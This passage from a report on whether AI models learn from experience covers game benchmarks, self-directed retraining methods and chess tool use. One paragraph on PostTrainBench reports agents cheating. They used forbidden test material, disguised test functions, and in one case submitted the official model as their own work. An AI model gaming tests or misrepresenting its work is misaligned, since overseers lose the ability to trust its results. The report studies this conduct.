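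The timing of compaction also affects scores. When compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of near the context limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. For these two models, the timing made about as much difference as practice did for most frontier models in October.

Thirteen people completed Epoch AI's human study, each playing up to ten games through a text interface with the same information as the models. The best scored 21 out of 21. Epoch AI measured learning by comparing each person's last two games with their first two. The participants knew that the early games didn't count, which could exaggerate their improvement, although nobody appeared to treat those games as unimportant.

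### Working out the rules in ARC-AGI-3

The model gets a rulebook in Earthborne Rangers, but it gets no instructions in ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games where it has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmarks, tested about 500 members of the public on the games, and people can solve all of them. The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions it takes, because the number of actions is a rough measure of how much experience the player needed to learn the game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

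ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's compaction for longer conversations. The scores below are percentages on the benchmark's semi-private games.

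| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement cites the 99.9% as evidence that the model "saturates" the benchmark. The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes two effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% when the harness preserved its earlier state, far above its score at maximum effort without preserved state. Preserving state therefore affected the score much more than how long the model reasoned before each action.

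The weights were the same under both harnesses. Astra could evidently work out the games, and much of the difference probably came from its having to rediscover things it hadn't written down. In the cases both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. OpenAI doesn't show the hidden reasoning, so nobody outside the company can check what it added to the visible notes.

Astra's visible notes were good, though. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record objects, rules and plans. One entry, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, lists in order the changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, records the turn, the player's position, whether they are carrying anything and which way they face. Notes like these are a written form of state tracking, and they let a model plan several actions ahead without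 working out the rules again each time.

In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The last program is especially useful for learning because a wrong prediction shows that one of the rules Astra assumed is wrong.

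At maximum effort under the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly. It is weaker evidence about games like Earthborne Rangers, because ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic. A rule that Astra has worked out correctly will keep working, whereas good play in a card game depends on what the player draws. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

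Action counts also cover only part of the experience relevant to Chollet's definition of intelligence. They leave out whatever Astra learned in training, which may have included similar games.

### Twelve hours on one problem

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gives a much more optimistic picture of learning from experience. It has 134 tasks in areas including software engineering, scientific research, optimisation, professional work, mathematical proofs and games. A model can work on each task for at least 12 hours. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours per task.

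Models get feedback in two ways. They can run tests or simulations in their own workspace as often as they like, and they can submit their work to a separate judge, which tests it against hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis. The main measure is the best score so far, averaged over all the tasks. *EdgeBench* fits the average with this curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here *t* is the time spent, *Smax* is the score the curve approaches, *tmid* is the time at which it reaches half that score, and *β* sets how sharply the curve rises.

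With rounded values of Smax = 55, tmid = 0.8 hours and β = 1, the formula comes close to Claude Opus 4.8's results. These values are illustrative, not the study's fitted ones. After two hours, the formula gives 55 / (1 + 0.4), or 39.3.

| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, reported score | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Formula | 39.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.6 |

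Most of the improvement comes early. With these values, working for another 12 hours would add less than two points.

*EdgeBench* explains the shape by treating a task as a network of small parts, where solving one part makes its neighbours easier to solve. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that the model has reached, then

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first, because the model has little to build on, and again at the end, because little is left to discover. It depends on the logarithm of time, assuming that each step up in difficulty multiplies how much the model has to search.

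The fit is very close, with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but that isn't strong support for the explanation because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Their typical errors were 0.398 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 for this one. Progress on single tasks is also much less regular, with plateaus and sudden jumps that disappear in the average. More usefully, curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of less than one point.

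In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, although only 27 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge graded the parts of the analysis separately, which helped the model find its largest weakness, the motion of the two objects that produced the waves. During the fifth hour it concentrated on that part and raised the part's score from 64.2 to 89.0.

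### Does learning speed double every three months?

*EdgeBench* also claims that the speed at which new models learn from their environments doubles roughly every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts had similar scores, averaging about 7 points, and defined learning speed as the number of points gained in two hours. Learning speed increased about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). That is one doubling every 74 days, but a line fitted to the leading models gives a slower rate of about three months per doubling.

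The improvement is probably real, because newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best. Calling it learning speed is more questionable, because models with similar first attempts may not have similar knowledge. A model might know a good algorithm from training but need an hour to program it, and its first submission wouldn't show that. More reliable coding would also raise the two-hour gain, even if the model learned nothing new from the feedback.

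The trend can't continue for long on this scale, either. The maximum score is 100, so a model that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points. The 18 tasks are also a small, specially selected part of the benchmark, and the newest model in the trend is two generations older than Astra.

### A better solution or a better player

A curve of best scores can rise without any learning. Suppose a player of Earthborne Rangers completes an average of 6 objectives per game, with a standard deviation of 2, and never improves. If the scores follow a bell curve, the player's best score will average about 9 after 10 games and 10 after 30. The player would seem to be improving by *EdgeBench*'s measure, while Epoch AI's comparison would correctly show no learning.

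The ByteDance researchers used 17 tasks to test whether luck over repeated attempts explained the improvement. Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run. When they split the time into six separate two-hour runs, deleted everything between runs and kept the best result, it scored 36.1, so luck doesn't explain all of the improvement. The experiment also gives an idea of how much performance is lost when a session ends without saving anything.

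However, some of that 6.9-point gain may not come from the kind of learning that matters for a game. A continuous run keeps its half-finished program as well as its lessons, and two hours may be too short to build a good program from scratch. An experiment could separate these effects by giving a fresh session the notes but not the program.

In most *EdgeBench* tasks, a model can make a change, test it, and go back to the previous version if the change fails, so it doesn't lose a good result. A player of Earthborne Rangers, however, has to earn its score again in every game. It can't repeat a good decision from the last game if the cards are different, and a single final score doesn't show which of a hundred decisions went wrong. ARC-AGI-3 is between the two, because a player still has to act well but can rely on the rules it has already worked out.

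*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in machine-learning research, between improving a solution within one task and starting the next task better prepared. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures this second kind of improvement in six fields. (It is also called CL-BENCH, but is unrelated to the benchmark of supplied texts.) In one task, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and its reward is the share of a 15-query budget that it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

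Each system answers the questions in order, with its experience, and also answers each one as if it were the first. The researchers then calculate

gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

If a model needs 10 queries per question without experience, it leaves a third of its budget unused. If experience reduces the number of queries to 7.5, it leaves half unused. With a maximum reward of 1, the gain is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%.

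The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, had a gain of 25.4%. With a notepad instead, the same model had a gain of 18.2% and a much lower overall score. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook of lessons, had a gain of only 8.6% and cost the most to run. Notes that a model writes for itself can therefore be worse than no notes, at least while the full history still fits in the context. Models also tended to rely too heavily on recent examples, or to keep an early mistaken belief after feedback contradicted it. All the models in this test are older than Astra, but the last fault resembles the contradictions that Generality Labs found in the Earthborne Rangers notes. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison using five series of 100 subtasks, letting models revise a collection of saved skills after each one.

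Some lessons are also much easier to convey in a note than others. "Always put this card in the deck" takes one line and helps in every later game. Avoiding fatigue requires a new judgement every round, so a note recommending it may change very little. Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives would be stronger evidence of growing skill if Epoch AI had banned the card in those games. The documentation doesn't specify whether the card was banned, and Epoch AI also runs new models with it allowed.

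## Retraining that a model directs itself

A change to the weights stays with the model in every session, unlike a note, and it can hold skills that are hard to write down, such as judging which captures are worth calculating. Since 2025, researchers have had language models do parts of this retraining. Some models write their own training material, some set themselves problems, and some run the whole training of a smaller model. All three methods have raised test scores, but in each case people picked the skill and started the training.

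### A model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to turn a text into training data for itself. They call this data a self-edit and their system SEAL. The texts were passages from SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions about each, and the model was Qwen2.5-7B. One round of training works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
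2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the statements.
3. The copy answers the questions without seeing the passage, and its accuracy becomes the score of the self-edit.
4. The program repeats this for five self-edits on each of 50 passages and keeps the best one for each passage.
5. It then trains the original model on the 50 winners, so that the model writes more self-edits like them.

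Steps 2 and 3 teach a copy of the model the facts in one passage, while step 5 teaches the model to write better lessons about any passage. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly after two rounds, on passages not used in training.

| What the copy trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
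| Passage and the original model's statements | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the SEAL-trained model's statements | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Training on statements it wrote itself raised its score by seven points, and learning to write better statements raised it by seven more. The small model's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is only 0.7 points on 974 questions, which could easily be luck. Its 4.4-point lead on 200 passages is more convincing.

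Each round took about six hours on two H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, because the program had to fine-tune and test 750 copies of the model. At $3 an hour per processor, two rounds would cost about $70. That is cheap for a lasting skill, but it is a lot to spend on a handful of passages that the model could already understand when they were in its context.

In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles. It picked from a menu of ready-made ways to vary the examples, along with settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The share of its choices that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. A human-designed configuration solved all eight test puzzles, but the researchers had selected those puzzles because they could be solved this way.

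In both experiments, people still supplied the passages, the questions and the correct answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the harness, but both that study and SEAL limit the model to writing data and settings for a fixed training procedure. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could also write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. This would be risky for chess, because a model that misreads a FEN would put the same mistake into its answer key.

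### Self-set problems and a checker

Python can check answers to programming problems, much as a rules checker can check chess moves. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had one model both set and solve such problems. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it sees some of this information and has to work out the rest. For example, if it is given a program that doubles every number in a list and the output [2, 6], a correct input is [1, 3]. In the hardest type of problem, the solver sees a few inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

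The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

proposer's reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails

If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is 0.875 if one attempt succeeds, 0.5 if four succeed, and zero if none do. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the model can still sometimes solve. The researchers started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

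The retraining raised the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of programming and mathematics tests. Its programming score rose by 5 points and its mathematics score by 15.2, to 39.1, although the retraining used no human-written mathematics problems. Some of this mathematical ability was probably latent before the retraining, because the general version of Qwen2.5-7B tuned to follow instructions scored 37.0. Larger models gained more. The average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion.

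Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside checker. Two copies of a model take the roles of Challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and Solver, which answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share *p* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched, and the cycle repeats.

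According to the paper, Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds of retraining. But the seven starting scores it lists average only 39.5, so the real gain may be nearer ten points. The average reached 48.1 after the first round, and the next two rounds together added one point.

A majority vote among a model's own answers is a weak substitute for a checker. Suppose a model judges whether a chess move is legal and is right 60% of the time on one kind of position. If its answers are independent, a majority of nine will be right about 73% of the time, so training on the vote helps. On a kind of position where the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and training will reinforce the mistake. Voting works better in mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another, than on yes-or-no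 questions, which have only one wrong answer. A model that overlooks pins would need a rules program to correct it. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information, using the search environment as an outside source of feedback.

### Self-play on small games

The rules of a two-player game determine who won, so the model needs no answer key. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. The winner gets a reward of 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw. Reinforcement learning makes the winner's responses more likely, and because the model plays itself, its opponent improves along with it.

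Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. The training program keeps a running average of the results for each game and seat, and trains on

advantage = result − average for that seat

If the first player averages 0.4, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

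Self-play training took 400 steps on eight H100s and raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, from 34.0 to 44.5. Training it instead to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7. A model already trained for reasoning gained much less from self-play, going from 60.4 to 61.8, so self-play may partly teach a model without that training to use abilities that reasoning models already use.

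The game results suggest the same. The trained model's win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18.7% to 59.5%, averaged over the three practised games and three new ones. But before training, the model did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to submit a usable move. The win rate in one new game, Pig Dice, rose from 0.2% to 99.8%, which accounts for about 17 of the 41 percentage points gained on average. The instruction-tuned version of the model had a win rate of 57.6% without any self-play.

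Liu and colleagues chose the three games because they expected them to exercise spatial reasoning, probability and strategy.

### Agents that train other models

Agents can also do the engineering work of retraining a model. Post-training is the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to post-train a small open model for a given test. The agents had internet access but were given no starter code or training data, and they had to choose the method themselves. The benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests.

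In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming of Gemma-3-4B, which initially scored 0% on the test. Claude found a public set of coding problems, filtered out any that overlapped with the test, and began training Gemma on about 203,000 examples. After almost six hours, the training was only 38% finished, and it timed out. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file, and Gemma scored 28.7%. With less than an hour left, Claude trained on 30,000 examples, and Gemma scored 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in model fees.

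Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall in the March 2026 results. The table compares the models it trained with the base models before training, with those base models given a few worked examples in the prompt, and with the versions their developers post-trained.

| Test | Untrained | Examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
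| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Nearly all of the agent's advantage over a prompt with examples comes from the test of tool calls. On the other six tests, the models it trained average 20.5, and the untrained models with examples average 21.8. The untrained models scored 8.5% on science questions where guessing would give 25%, so many of their answers must have been in the wrong format. Much of what the agent taught was probably how to present an answer.

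Newer agents have done considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) covers three of the four base models. For Qwen3-4B, the untrained version averaged 4.5 and the official one 44.8. The version trained by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5, and the one trained by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 30.8. Sol closed 79% of the gap to the official version, while Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four models in March. These shares aren't strictly comparable, because a single base model may be easier than the full set. Sol's version beat the official one at tool calls, 93.5 to 84.0, but scored only 13.6 in creative writing, compared with 49.2 for the official version.

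An agent that beats the official version on one test also has an easier task than the developer, who has to make a model good at many things at once. In the March study, an agent trained a Gemma model to score 89% on tool calls, compared with 67% for Google's version. Rank and colleagues didn't require the trained models to keep any other skill.

The agents were cheap compared with a research team. Training a full set of 28 models cost $600 to $750 in Opus 4.6 fees and up to $840 in processor time, or roughly $55 per model in total.

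The agents also cheated. A language model acting as judge flagged Opus 4.6 for using forbidden test material in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case, Opus renamed functions from the test but kept their logic and test cases. An agent running Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own work after its training attempts produced garbage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% result, repeatedly trained on tool-call test data that the data's publisher had labelled "train". Flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, so the 89% run must have passed the judge, though the researchers acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

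People wrote the test, the rules and the judge, and the judge is hard to do without because of how the agents behave. People also do much of the work behind recent improvements. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents a more structured routine for planning, preparing data and keeping records. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks to train a model to do this kind of work.

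### Keeping the old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network trains on something new. Suppose a toy network has two weights, *x* and *y*, both equal to 1. An old skill works when x + y = 2, and a new skill needs x = 3. Training on the new skill alone moves *x* to 3 but leaves *y* at 1, because *y* has no effect on the new task. The sum is now 4, so the old skill fails. Both skills would work if training had also moved *y* to −1.

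Zweiger and colleagues measured forgetting by having a model edit itself on eight passages in sequence, retesting it after each edit on all the passages it had seen. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but never collapsed completely. Most measurements had a standard error of about three percentage points, so the overall decline is stronger evidence of forgetting than the change after any single edit. Passages can interfere with one another even when the model learns them all at once. The SEAL-trained model answered 47.0% of questions correctly when it studied passages one at a time, and 43.8% when it studied 200 together.

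The usual way to protect old skills is to mix old examples into the new training. When Schultz and colleagues taught MAV to write search trees, for instance, 60% of the training mixture was data of the original kind. This works if someone has kept suitable examples of the old skills. A chatbot has thousands of skills, so one that directed its own retraining would also need a way to select which ones to protect and test. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that lower accuracy on earlier material, or restricting each update to changes that don't alter earlier answers, though their own method, SEAL, does neither.

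Research on continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring skills without losing old ones, doesn't always involve changing a model's weights. In 2026, Asawa and colleagues measured a 25.4% gain in a model that had its whole history in its context. The model did improve from experience, but it avoided the forgetting problem because its weights stayed the same.

Self-written data brings a related danger called model collapse. When each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before, rare material drops out and the output becomes less varied. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that even a small share of such data can do harm. Huang and colleagues' penalty for repetitive questions guards against some of this loss of variety.

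### Which steps people still perform

| | Chose the skill | Wrote the exercises | Supplied the feedback | Started the training | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing (SEAL) | Researchers | Model, from supplied passages | Supplied questions and answers | Researchers | Faded gradually with further edits |
| Self-set problems (Absolute Zero) | Researchers | Model | Python | Researchers | Present at the end of training |
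| Self-set problems (R-Zero) | Researchers | Model | The model's own majority vote | Researchers | Models also did better after later fine-tuning on labelled data |
| Self-play (SPIRAL) | Researchers, through the choice of games | Model, by playing | Rules of the games | Researchers | Held through 400 steps with the seat correction |
| Agent-run training (PostTrainBench) | Researchers | Agent, mostly from public data | Supplied test | Agent, on instruction | Saved in a separate model and tested on one skill |

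The models now mostly choose their own exercises. This is an advance on Earthborne Rangers, where models chose their practice badly, but the training program made choosing much easier by rewarding problems of the right difficulty. None of these models had to discover that it was bad at something, which may be the hardest step to leave to a model because models are so overconfident about their own success.

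Zhang and colleagues distinguish systems that improve within a fixed method from systems that improve their own ability to improve, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the second kind. SEAL did this to a small degree, since its model got better at writing lessons for itself, but the benefit tapered off after two rounds. Zhang and colleagues also argue that self-improvement loops still depend on outside tests and soon level off. R-Zero's small gains after its first round are consistent with that leveling off. However, a few rounds with small models can't establish a permanent limit, and Zhao and colleagues found that their larger models kept improving for longer than the smallest one.

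In March, Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach scores of around 30 fairly easily by teaching base models to follow instructions and format answers. They thought that approaching the official models' scores would be harder and would probably require reinforcement learning, help from stronger models, or new methods. Sol's score of 36.5 is consistent with the first part of that forecast. Rank and colleagues also suggest that the remaining gap may close faster than expected, but they are extrapolating from only about six months of progress.

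Developers' statements about automated research are a different kind of evidence, because outsiders usually can't repeat the internal tests behind them. Rank and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, sped up some tasks but couldn't yet do an entry-level researcher's job. That model is several generations old, and Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high as Sonnet 4.5 on PostTrainBench. Speeding up a company's research is also different from a model noticing and fixing its own weaknesses. For example, an agent could write most of the code for its successor while people decide what the successor should learn.

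### Could an agent train itself to play chess?

Chess seems well suited to self-directed retraining, since feedback on moves is easy to get and agents can already write, run and repair a training loop. Coding agents have also written dozens of working chess engines at people's request. None of the experiments above trained a model on chess, but they suggest where an attempt would have difficulty.

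Computing time would limit the agent's options. One processor core running Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per grade produces 720,000 grades in ten hours. Ruoss and colleagues used 15.3 billion. Even 64 cores would supply about 0.3% of that in the same time. Unless the agent found graded positions to download, its network would probably be far weaker than theirs.

Self-play would avoid the need for an engine, as it did for AlphaZero, but a language model might get stuck early. Counting illegal moves as losses would teach it to play legally. After that, two copies that can't deliver checkmate would mostly draw, as GPT-4o did in 27 of its 30 games against a random mover. If every game is a draw, every result matches the average, so the model has nothing to learn from. The agent could fix this by starting from simple endgames or by letting Stockfish judge unfinished games, but it would have to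 diagnose the problem and redesign its practice itself.

Even a successful attempt might not give the agent the skill. If it trained a separate chess network, it would have a tool to call, but its own weights would not change. Changing them requires access that users of Claude or GPT models don't have. An open model could train a copy of itself, but the copy might forget other things, and the computing would cost much more than for a small chess network.

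The last obstacle is the instructions, since an agent told to build a chess network doesn't have to work out for itself what to learn. A stricter experiment would give an open model a computing budget and a week to prepare for a broad set of tests that included chess, with no hint about its weaknesses. The researchers would watch whether it tested its own chess, decided to spend time on it, and built practice that fixed the fault. They would then retest its chess and its other skills in new sessions. They would also have to inspect the result, because the model could download Leela and submit it, which would be the chess equivalent of what the Kimi agent did.

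## Systems that add engines, programs and memory to a language model

Someone who wants a good chess move rarely cares whether it came from a language model or from something attached to it. A harness can let the model call an engine, run a program the model has written, or give it notes, a list of legal moves and extra attempts. Researchers can also connect the model's network to a chess network. The language model does much more of the work in some of these systems than in others.

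### Calling an engine

In the position from the first section, White has played 4. Nc3 and White's bishop pins Black's knight on c6. Suppose the harness gives the model a tool called `best_move`, which takes a FEN and a time limit.

1. The harness puts a description of the tool in the context, along with the moves so far.
2. The model writes a request in the agreed format:

```
best_move(fen="r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/4P3/2N2N2/PPPP1PPP/R1BQK2R b KQkq - 1 4", seconds=1)
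```

3. The harness recognises the request, pauses the model and runs Stockfish on that FEN for one second.
4. Stockfish returns a move, say c8d7, which puts Black's bishop on d7. The harness adds it to the context.
5. The model reads the result and submits the move.

The language model decides whether to call Stockfish and writes the FEN, which can be wrong. If the FEN still shows Black's pawn on d7 after it has moved to d6, the knight on c6 isn't pinned in that position. Stockfish might then return c6d4, which is reasonable in that position but illegal in the real game. A harness that tracks the board itself avoids this error, but it leaves the language model with almost nothing to do, and a ten-line script could make the same calls and play just as well.

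The idea is older than ChatGPT. MRKL, a design that the company AI21 Labs described in 2022, combined a language model with expert modules such as a calculator and a database, and a router sent each request to the module that seemed most suitable. Toolformer, a system from Meta's researchers in 2023, trained the model to make that decision itself. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and a program ran them and kept a call only if

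loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the words that follow. If a sentence says that 27 times 14 is 378, a calculator call just before the answer makes 378 much easier to predict, so the call is kept. The model then trained on the text with the kept calls included.

Toolformer couldn't use one tool's result as the input to another. Current agents do this constantly, in a loop of calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

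### Deciding when to call

Toolformer's rule judges a call after seeing its result, but a model in use has to decide beforehand. Suppose it would succeed with probability *p* alone and *q* with the tool, and the call costs *c*, measured as a share of what success is worth. The call is worthwhile if

q − p > c

When Stockfish is free and always available, the model should call it on every move, which doesn't require judging its own ability. If calls are expensive or limited, the model has to judge when it needs help, and models' general overconfidence makes them likely to call too rarely. For example, a model that predicts it will solve 84% of puzzles but solves only 40% would not call a tool that solves 80%.

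How well the model's confidence estimates rank its moves also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro made mistakes in about 11% of the Princeton positions, which would be roughly four in a 40-move game. If it consulted an engine on ten moves chosen at random, it would catch one mistake on average. If its confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 and followed the overlapping bell curves from the contract example, consulting the engine on the ten moves it was least confident about would catch about two.

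A test of how well a model decides when to call a tool has to count missed calls and needless calls separately, because a model that always calls a tool never misses a necessary call. The chess experiments give only indirect evidence about these decisions. In *LLM CHESS*, some models asked for the legal moves and then played a move that wasn't on the list, so even a correct decision to call a tool doesn't guarantee that the model will use the result.

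### Writing a program that plays

A model that plays badly may be able to write a program that plays well. In 2026 a user asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, to play Stockfish at increasing skill levels. ChatGPT won at levels 0, 1 and 4, drew by stalemate at levels 2 and 3, and lost at level 5 and above. When the user asked how it had played, ChatGPT replied that it had written a Python program that followed a fixed policy.

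The user then told ChatGPT to analyse each of Stockfish's moves and choose its own reply. After a few attempts it beat Stockfish at level 6, sacrificing a rook and giving checkmate on move 39. The user estimated ChatGPT's strength at around 1600 on the FIDE scale. One win after several attempts is weak evidence for that, since a player with a 20% chance of winning each game has a 67% chance of winning at least once in five games. ChatGPT may also have kept using code in the later games, since the only evidence that it stopped is its own description of what it did.

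Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a more systematic version in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games, and asked it to write a working copy of the game in Python, which they call a code world model. An ordinary search program then used the copy to choose moves.

*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that such a copy needs. They include one that lists the legal moves, one that applies a move and returns the new position, and one that gives the result when the game ends. Ordinary chess wasn't among the ten games that Lehrach and colleagues used, but it shows how the parts fit together. In the position above:

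1. The search asks the program for Black's legal moves. The program returns 27 and leaves out the knight's move to d4, because it would expose the king.
2. The search tries Bd7, and the program returns the new position. The bishop now shields the king, so if White castles, the knight's move to d4 appears on Black's next list.
3. The search finishes the game with random moves and asks the program who won. It does this ten times and averages the results.
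4. After 1,000 of these explorations, spread over the possible moves, it plays the move that looks best.

The language model takes no part in the game once it has written the program. Step 3 would work badly in ordinary chess because random players seldom reach checkmate, so most results would be draws. The researchers also had Gemini write functions that estimate who is ahead, and held a tournament to select the best one. They used such a function in two of the ten games.

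The first draft of a program often has errors, so the researchers turned every step of the recorded games into automatic tests. If Gemini's program allowed the pinned knight to move and the record didn't, the test would fail. After each failure, Gemini received the error message and revised the program, until every test passed or the budget ran out.

For all five games with no hidden information, Gemini wrote a program that reproduced the rules correctly. One of the games was a chess variant invented for the study, so Gemini couldn't have copied its code from the internet. In all five games, search with these programs beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves on its own, and did about as well as the same search with the true rules. Some of the wins may have come from forfeits, since a player that failed to give a valid move in time lost.

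*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the comparison on Connect Four. The written program with search beat the same model playing directly, 29 games to 1. All the paper's runs together cost about $2 in model fees.

Passing every test doesn't prove that a program is right, because the tests cover only what happened in the recorded games. If an unusual rule, such as en passant, came up in one random game in 20, five recorded games would miss it 77% of the time. The search can make such a gap worse, because if the program wrongly allows a winning move, the search will favour that move and the system will lose the real game.

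Games with hidden cards are harder because the program also has to guess what the player can't see. The researchers test whether each guess would have produced the cards and actions that the player saw. The table covers the easier version of the task, in which the recorded games reveal the hidden cards.

| Game | New to the model? | Test steps reproduced correctly | Calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
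| Leduc poker | No | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Quadranto | Yes | 100% | 6 |
| Bargaining | No | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war | Yes | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | No | 74.6% | 500 |

Gin rummy used all 500 calls allowed. The paper's text gives the program's accuracy as 79%, but the program fails either way. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure, because gin rummy is far better known than Quadranto, which the researchers invented. The faulty program still matched or beat Gemini, because Gemini played gin rummy very badly.

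### Joining a chess network to a language model

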